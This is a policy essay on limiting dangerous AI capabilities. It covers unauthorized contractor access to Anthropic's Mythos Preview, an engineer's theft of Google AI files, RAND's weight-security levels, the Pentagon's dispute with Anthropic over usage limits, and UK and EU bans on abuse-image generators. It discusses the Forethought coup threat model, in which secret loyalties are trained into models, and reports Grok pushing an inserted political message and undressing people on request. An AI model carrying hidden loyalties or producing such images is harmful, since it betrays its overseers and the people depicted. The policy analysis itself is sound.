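People noticed the May edit quickly because it made Grok raise the subject in public replies to unrelated questions. If someone had instead lifted a restriction on one rare kind of request, perhaps only the few users who made such requests would have noticed, and some of them would not have wanted to report it.

### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

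Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but it relied on those organisations and its own contractors to control their staff. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Fortune (2026) described the forum as a private chat on Discord. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluations for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

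The evidence that this happened is fairly good. Bloomberg's source was anonymous but backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic confirming that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." The company said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It is unclear from the statement whether the company had noticed anything before journalists asked.

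The source said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. If that's true, the group seems to have chosen not to. Another small group could have spent the same two weeks using it to look for flaws in hospital software.

If Anthropic had never trained Mythos to be so good at hacking, the intruders would have found a much less dangerous model. But the approved organisations would have had the same weaker model, and Project Glasswing would have had little point.

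Removing the skill from a public copy would have made no difference, because these people didn't gain access through one. Evaluators need the full model, including its dangerous skills, to measure how dangerous it is. As long as developers hire outside evaluators, which they have good reason to do, some people outside the company will have access to that model.

Requiring two people to change a restriction wouldn't have helped either, since nobody changed one. The account had permission to use Mythos, and the wrong people were using it. The developer would have had to check identities more often, or give each contractor only the access its tests required. Both measures cost money and annoy evaluators, but they are easier to justify for a few contractors than for millions of ordinary customers.

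The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the account, much as AT&T cut off Securus.

### The files Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

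In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand because theft of trade secrets requires no link to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The case therefore confirms that an insider took files, but not that he spied for a state.

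The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that Google restricted the most sensitive of these documents to employees whose work concerned them, and that Ding was one of those employees, so he already had access. Google also logged employees' file transfers and monitored some of the data leaving its network. According to the indictment, Google noticed a later set of uploads in December 2023 and questioned him, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, about 19 months after they began. It had learned that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing, so it reviewed his network history, which was detailed enough to reconstruct what he had done.

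Ding's signed statement that the files were gone offered even less protection. Prosecutors said he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which would be after he signed the statement.

Ding's lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The FBI seized Ding's devices in January 2024, so Google may have been lucky. But the indictment quotes a document about Google's computing platform that Ding circulated at his company, which says in part, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

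The files described Google's custom chips, the machines that hold them and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Model weights do not appear in the indictment's general description of the stolen secrets. The files Ding took could help someone train their own model on any data they liked, so leaving a dangerous skill out of Google's models, or removing it from the public version, would have made no difference. Creation limits have an easily missed gap, because a developer can keep a capability out of its models and still lose the know-how that lets someone else create it.

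A rule that two people must approve any change to a restriction wouldn't have applied to him either, because he didn't change any restrictions. Google could have required a colleague's approval before confidential files left its network, and that colleague might have asked why they were going to a personal account. But it would hardly have been practical to require approval each time an engineer read a design document, since engineers do that all day.

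Ding was punished, though not severely. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September he was sentenced to one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. According to the indictment, the first Chinese company offered him a salary of about $14,800 a month, so the restitution equals roughly 13 months' pay. He is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has also sanctioned his business network. These penalties might still frighten an engineer with a career in America, but someone who expected to be safely abroad before anybody noticed the theft would have less reason to worry.

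### How well companies guard the weights

Weights are in some ways easier to protect than know-how. An engineer can remember how a chip works after leaving the company, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Few employees ever need to copy the weights, so a company can require two people to approve it without stopping everyone's work. The file is also enormous. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, and the company lets only a million bytes a second leave the computers that hold them, then copying the whole model out would take

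1,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

That gives the security team time to notice. (A chatbot's answers are only text, so the company can send out a great many of them under a limit of this sort.)

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, listed 38 ways that attackers might steal a model and set out five security levels for this kind of protection. Companies and policymakers still use these levels as a common vocabulary.

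| Level | Whom the protection should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In the meantime, it advised keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access to the weights, and running a programme to detect insider threats.

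Anthropic's ASL-3 standard shows how hard it is to guard against insiders. When the company turned on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Days earlier, it had revised its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to systems that process the weights. The standard also excluded states that specifically target the company. These exclusions may well have been honest admissions, but they cover the two kinds of thief who worry people most.

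In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy again and, citing RAND's assessment, gave SL5 as an example of a protection that one company can't achieve alone. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised in 2025, recommends security levels from RAND's scale that rise with a model's abilities, from SL2 for one that could significantly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. But these levels are targets, and outsiders can't tell from them how well a company's data centre would withstand a real attack.

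If the most capable states can still steal a model they badly want, the restrictions on using Mythos constrain such a state only until it decides that Mythos is worth the effort of stealing.

### Staff who can retrain a model

The developer's own staff are better placed than a thief to restore what a filter removed. They already have the computers, training software and expertise, and may also have the removed documents. The computing would cost more for a leading model than the $100 or less estimated for *Deep Ignorance*, but a company that trains such models could easily afford it.

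Still, filtering makes an insider's job harder. Changing a prompt or a classifier setting can take a minute, but retraining a model means collecting the right text, reserving chips, running the job for hours or longer and finding somewhere to run the result. Each step gives colleagues another chance to ask what is going on, and the company can require a second person to approve training on a forbidden subject. This is a decent defence against one rogue employee but a poor one against the person who appoints both approvers.

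### If the people in charge break the rules

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider that last case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They point out that seizing power has always required many people, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep turning up for work, and that these people can refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

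They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff, including in the army, with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could give models a secret loyalty, which the models might pass on to later systems they help build, perhaps including military ones. Or a few leaders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them without restrictions to plan strategy, hack opponents and design weapons.

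The Grok edits are a small and very crude version of the secret loyalty. Somebody changed a widely used model to push a political message, and xAI's review process failed to stop it. But the instruction was in a text file, where anyone at xAI could find and delete it. A loyalty trained into the weights would be much harder to find, particularly if it showed in the model's behavior only in rare circumstances.

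The argument assumes that AI systems will become good enough to replace the people whose refusal now protects everyone else and, in the third route, that one group will gain a large lead over its rivals. Nobody yet knows whether either will happen. Such a lead might seem unlikely, since Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models like Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. If several companies and governments have similar systems, none of them can easily overpower the rest. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI can do AI research, a company that starts slightly ahead might pull far ahead quickly, before anyone outside knows. I don't think that possibility is remote enough to ignore, though it is much more speculative than an engineer copying files.

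The proposed safeguards mostly limit how the people in charge can use AI. Developers would adopt rules against helping anyone seize power, train models to follow them, and enforce the same rules on their own executives' use of internal models. Outside auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and strong security would make it harder to tamper with a model during training. Companies would tell several independent bodies what their best systems can do and how they are using them, and would share powerful capabilities so that no one group had exclusive access. Governments would buy AI from more than one supplier and require military systems to obey the law instead of an individual commander.

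Some of this conflicts with RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to the weights, which would leave fewer witnesses if the leaders misused the weights. The conflict is only partial, because an auditor can read records of what executives asked a model to do without being able to copy the model. But sharing access to a model that is good at hacking also gives more people the chance to misuse it, as Anthropic found with a single contractor.

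Creation limits would not easily stop insiders, because a company is unlikely to leave out planning, persuasion and programming, the skills that make a model worth building. Even if it did, its leaders could order them put back. Requiring two people to approve a change helps only if the leaders can't dismiss the second person, who would have to answer to somebody else, such as a court, a legislature or an independent regulator. A government agency could also fill this role, but governments buy these models too and may want the restrictions removed.

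## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on the government's use of Claude. These barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. One federal court has thrown out the declaration under the narrower law, but another has upheld the one under the broader law.

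### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always excluded the two disputed uses.

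That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In a January memo, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints."

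American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the suspicion. Press reports later said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon he had no objection. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with him, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

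Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable," and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat.

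Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

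Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many vendors who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. Under Hegseth's January order, any new AI contract was supposed to permit every lawful use. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Still, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

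### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252, from 2010, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges to the use of Section 4713, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March.

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the California case went ahead. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

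On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology." The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael was the official negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

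Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition either. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read that as meaning hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas explained that Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The word "adversary" doesn't appear in that definition. Katsas held that good intentions make no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic admitted that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. The majority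 found these facts and the quarrel over the overseas operation sufficient.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, she thought the word meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that officials dislike. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in and being treated as a national security threat.

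The two laws define the risk differently, so the rulings are compatible on that point, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the rulings conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. Because the Pentagon acted only when negotiations broke down, the majority concluded that it did so because Anthropic had refused the contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from a similar timeline. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance, and nobody called them a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

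Both arguments from timing have some force, since neither the campaigning nor the restrictions were new. The change in February was Anthropic's public refusal, which was both a negotiating position and political speech. Lin could also find punishment more easily, because she was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

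On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians are among those supporting the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Section 4713 designation remains in force, and contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work.

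### Three ways to enforce a limit on a government

An AI supplier can restrict how its model is used through the contract, by training the model to refuse, or by keeping the power to change or withdraw the service. The Pentagon objected to all three, but some of its objections were much better founded than others.

The two prohibitions that started the dispute existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an analyst had given Claude the text messages of an entire city, Anthropic could have learned of it only from a contractor or a newspaper.

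No court has made the Pentagon accept such a term. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose another vendor, and her ruling protects Anthropic only from punishment for refusing publicly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. The majority's ruling gives suppliers less protection than Lin's, because it also lets the Pentagon bar its other contractors from using the product in their work for the Pentagon.

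Claude's trained refusals had caused only modest trouble. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Claude Gov retains some of Anthropic's safety training. Its monitoring software can score prompts for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behaviour through training as a security risk. That reasoning could apply to practically any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some things. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A secretary who follows the majority's reading could therefore designate almost any developer, and would presumably choose the ones that object. CCIA, a technology trade association,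 complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

The Pentagon's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. Michael told the California court on 17 March that this was reasonably likely. A week later he had dropped the claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. Anthropic had shown, without being contradicted, that it can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military installs it. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable from its own servers under the June export controls.

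The remaining concern was Anthropic's influence over the next version. The Pentagon could keep running the old one, but Katsas answered that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The concern is reasonable. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests might well miss something like a secret loyalty. Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would fail and no reason to think Anthropic would try such a thing. The courts differ on this point partly because the D.C. Circuit asked whether Anthropic could deny the Pentagon a function, while Lin asked whether Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage.

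Even refusing to sell, which seems to be the supplier's safest option, may not fully protect it, since Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. He didn't carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide whether the government can compel a company to supply a model without its restrictions.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, but they did not elect Amodei. On this view, if the law permits something it shouldn't, Congress can change it for everyone, which is better than each software company writing its own rules of war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

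According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. An officer facing an incoming attack would understandably not want to wait for a software company to answer. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. Claude was also built into other contractors' products, so the Pentagon couldn't have removed it just by declining to buy it directly. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use.

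Anthropic replied that it had never tried to choose military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude wasn't reliable enough, which a manufacturer is well placed to know. A company that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the sale is legal.

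The objection to surveillance was different, because Claude might be quite good at it. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day, averaging 40 tokens. At Mythos's input price of $8 per million tokens, having Claude read all of them would cost

1,000,000 × 50 × 40 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $16,000 a day

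before the cost of its answers. If a human analyst could read 5,000 messages a day, the same job would take 10,000 analysts. For most of the history of surveillance law, the shortage of analysts protected people whom the law didn't. "All lawful uses" would let the Pentagon make full use of whatever gaps remain, including purchases from data brokers. Agencies have also broken the surveillance rules they do have, as the FBI did for years.

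The democratic argument is therefore weaker for secret surveillance than for war in general, because voters can punish a president for a war they can see but can't easily object to a search programme they have never heard of. Hegseth's talk of a veto is also hard to reconcile with his remark that he had plenty of other vendors, since the government can buy elsewhere if one supplier refuses. The Pentagon's complaint would be much stronger if every capable developer insisted on the same terms, because a few executives could then decide what the military was able to do.

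But a contract is a poor substitute for a law, even for people who share Anthropic's worries. The company had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. A different chief executive might give up the remaining two, and Americans would have no say in the decision.

### Could Anthropic have left the capability out?

The contract's wording would have mattered much less if Claude had been unable to sort people's messages or choose targets. But both disputed uses require mostly ordinary skills.

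To monitor a population's messages, a model has to read each one, identify its subject, pick out names and link them to other records. Companies need the same abilities to process customer complaints, as do hospitals handling referral letters. Filtering training data can remove specialised facts, but a model learns reading comprehension from almost all of its training text. Even if a developer removed every manual on intelligence work, an analyst could still explain the task to the model in a paragraph. Anything that stopped Claude from identifying emails that mention a protest would probably also stop it from identifying emails that mention a late delivery.

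Face recognition is a better candidate for prevention. A developer can decline to train a model to match photographs with names, and most customers would barely notice. That would keep one surveillance tool out of Claude, but the Pentagon could connect Claude to another company's face recognition software. Claude could also work out who somebody is from their job, town and the people they write to, which again requires only the ability to read.

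Limiting what a model is trained on looks slightly more promising for autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit describes such a weapon as a system that identifies a military target, determines that the conditions for attacking are met, and launches the strike. A general model that can interpret pictures, follow written rules and operate software already has a rough version of each skill. Anthropic could avoid training Claude on drone footage and weapons controls, much as it avoided training Opus 5 on hacking, and would lose little ordinary business. Claude would then work less well in a weapon, at least until a contractor supplied the missing training or attached a specialised targeting system.

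Claude's current unreliability similarly limits its dangerous capabilities by accident, and Anthropic is gradually removing that limit by improving its models. As Claude makes fewer mistakes, Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons will get weaker, but its case against mass surveillance will get stronger.

Training Claude to refuse would not solve the surveillance problem either. A request to translate and summarise one message looks the same whether the police have a warrant for it or it is one of 50 million. The two cases differ in where the message came from and how many others the government is processing, and Claude may not have either piece of information.

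Mass surveillance depends on a large store of records and the computing power to go through it, neither of which is part of the model. The measure most likely to prevent it is therefore a conventional limit on data collection. If the government didn't have Americans' messages and couldn't buy their location histories, Claude would have no such records to sort. Congress could impose that limit, but Anthropic can only keep Claude out of the work by refusing to supply it, and the Pentagon's other vendors also sell models that can read these records.

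## Laws against making an AI tool: generators of child sexual abuse images

Unlike Anthropic's contract terms, which could bind only its customers, legislation can bind everyone. Legislatures have to decide how far to regulate the people who build AI and the people who use it. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants the law to focus on use. Britain and the European Union have nevertheless legislated against one kind of AI tool itself, generators of child sexual abuse images.

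### The hammer argument

If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the manufacturer. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, argues that lawmakers should treat AI the same way. Perault reasons that fraud is illegal with or without a chatbot's help, so prosecutors mostly need money and technical training, not new laws about models. He adds that rules on development favour large companies over startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance. Obama's science advisers had similarly recommended that data policy focus on harmful uses instead of collection.

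The firm invests in AI startups, so it isn't neutral, but part of its argument is right. Nobody can yet define a dangerous model nearly as precisely as a statute can define fraud, which a judge can recognise.

Governments regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines because lawsuits cannot undo the deaths that unsafe products cause. American law also makes it a crime to engrave a plate for counterfeiting dollar bills, even if the engraver never spends a note. Punishing users works well when the police can find them, they have something to lose, and a court can remedy the damage, but it works badly against someone who releases a virus.

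Andreessen Horowitz also accepts more regulation than its slogan implies. Its *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for help with weapons of mass destruction and for the ability to evade human control. It would have Congress, not the states, lead on regulating model development. It would also make developers disclose facts about each model such as its release date, supported languages and licence terms, but not whether it can write an exploit.

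### Duties on developers in California and the EU

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is close to the kind of law Perault opposes, because it applies to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing, 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

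Few startups will ever reach that threshold. Restoring the largest of the filtered protein models took up to 24 exaFLOPs (2.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations) and cost $79. At the same rate, a training run at California's threshold would cost

$79 × 10²⁶ / (2.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ $330 million

A company that can spend this on one model can afford a lawyer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. It applies to anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

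Both laws mostly require developers to find out what their models can do and report it, and neither forbids creating any particular capability. The information helps whether the eventual limit is on creation or on use. The best argument for these laws is that a developer can still retrain or withhold a model before release, but once the weights are public, a law on use can only punish people one at a time, after they misuse the model.

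### The British offence

Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess such a thing, supply it or offer to supply it. The "thing" can be a program, a computer file or an online service, so the definition covers both a set of model weights and a website that runs them. The prosecution doesn't have to find any images, and the maximum sentence is five years.

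The exceptions are narrow. A person has a defence if someone sent them the generator unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they possessed or supplied it without knowing or having reason to suspect what it was. Police investigators, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom (the communications regulator) have defences for their work. A company that hosts other people's files is not liable if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. Directors who consent to their company's offence also commit it personally.

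To learn whether its safeguards work, a developer has to try to make its model produce an abuse image, and succeeding would be a crime. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, warned that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or check whether a repair has worked. The act therefore includes a separate provision that lets a minister make regulations authorising particular organisations to test. A government memorandum to the UK Parliament describes this as legal protection for organisations with a legitimate need to examine such tools, including the generators themselves.

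The act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. As of late July, ministers had not yet brought section 72 into force.

### Why banning the images was not enough

AI-generated abuse images were already illegal to make, possess or distribute in Britain. But the fine-tuned models used to make them were not, the government explained in a House of Lords debate in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some then sell these models to other offenders at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks abuse material, found one web page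 linking to models based on the likenesses of 128 named victims.

Under the old law, someone could buy and keep one of these models without committing a specific offence until they used it to make a picture. One model can also produce any number of pictures, each of which police have to find separately. The factsheet describes a scan that lets border officers check the files on a phone against a national database of known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The scan can't recognise newly generated pictures because they aren't in the database. A ban on possessing the model gives police something more stable to look for.

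The number of images is also growing. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The charity found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, and the percentage increase in the factsheet implies that it found about 13 the year before. These figures cover only what analysts came across, and analysts may have searched harder, but that is unlikely to explain most of the increase in videos.

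An American legislature would have more trouble banning even the images. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appear to show children, because the ban restricted too much lawful speech. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how far British and American law now differ. Perault's advice to punish harmful use works less well in a country whose constitution protects some of that use.

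### Grok's image editor

Most people who make sexual images with AI don't fine-tune a model. Around the start of 2026, users of X found they could post a request under someone's photograph and have Grok undress the person in it. They generated thousands of nude images, including some of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

xAI's terms of use already forbade sexual images of children and pornographic images of real people. The company also ran the model on its own servers, so it was in as good a position to enforce its rules as Anthropic is with Fable. But the software carried out many of the forbidden requests, and users often needed no jailbreak. xAI had blamed the 2025 edits to Grok's instructions on unauthorised changes. This time the public was using a feature that the company had chosen to offer.

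X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but didn't change what they could ask for. Later in January it announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own before the end of the month.

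As with AT&T and the sheriff's phone searches, xAI could have closed the gap at any time but did so only after the public found out. A company can quickly repair use limits on its own servers, but somebody there has to want them to work. Grok's users broke the rules openly, and xAI had less reason than a regulator to spend money stopping them.

### The EU's ban

The EU responded by amending the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission's original amendments, published in November 2025, did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European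 Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

A company breaks the rule if it offers a system for either purpose. It can also break the rule by offering a general image generator without adequate safeguards, if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without "significant technical modification." This second test fits Grok well. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the forbidden material. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

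Michael McNamara, a member of parliament who helped negotiate the amendments, called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That is accurate for an app with no other purpose. For a general model, the rule is closer to a compulsory limit on use, because the company may keep the capability as long as it has proper safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images.

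Britain has a similar ban on tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids making or supplying these tools but not possessing them, and it gives developers a defence that section 72 lacks. A tool for making intimate pictures of adults may have some lawful use because adults, unlike children, can consent to such pictures.

| Law | What it forbids | How the developer of a general model can comply | Maximum penalty | Start date |
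|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 72 | Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Not making or adapting the model for that purpose | 5 years in prison | Not in force as of late July 2026 |
| UK, section 99 | Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent | 3 years in prison | 29 June 2026 |
| EU ban | Offering or using a system to make either kind of image | Adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 2 December 2026 |

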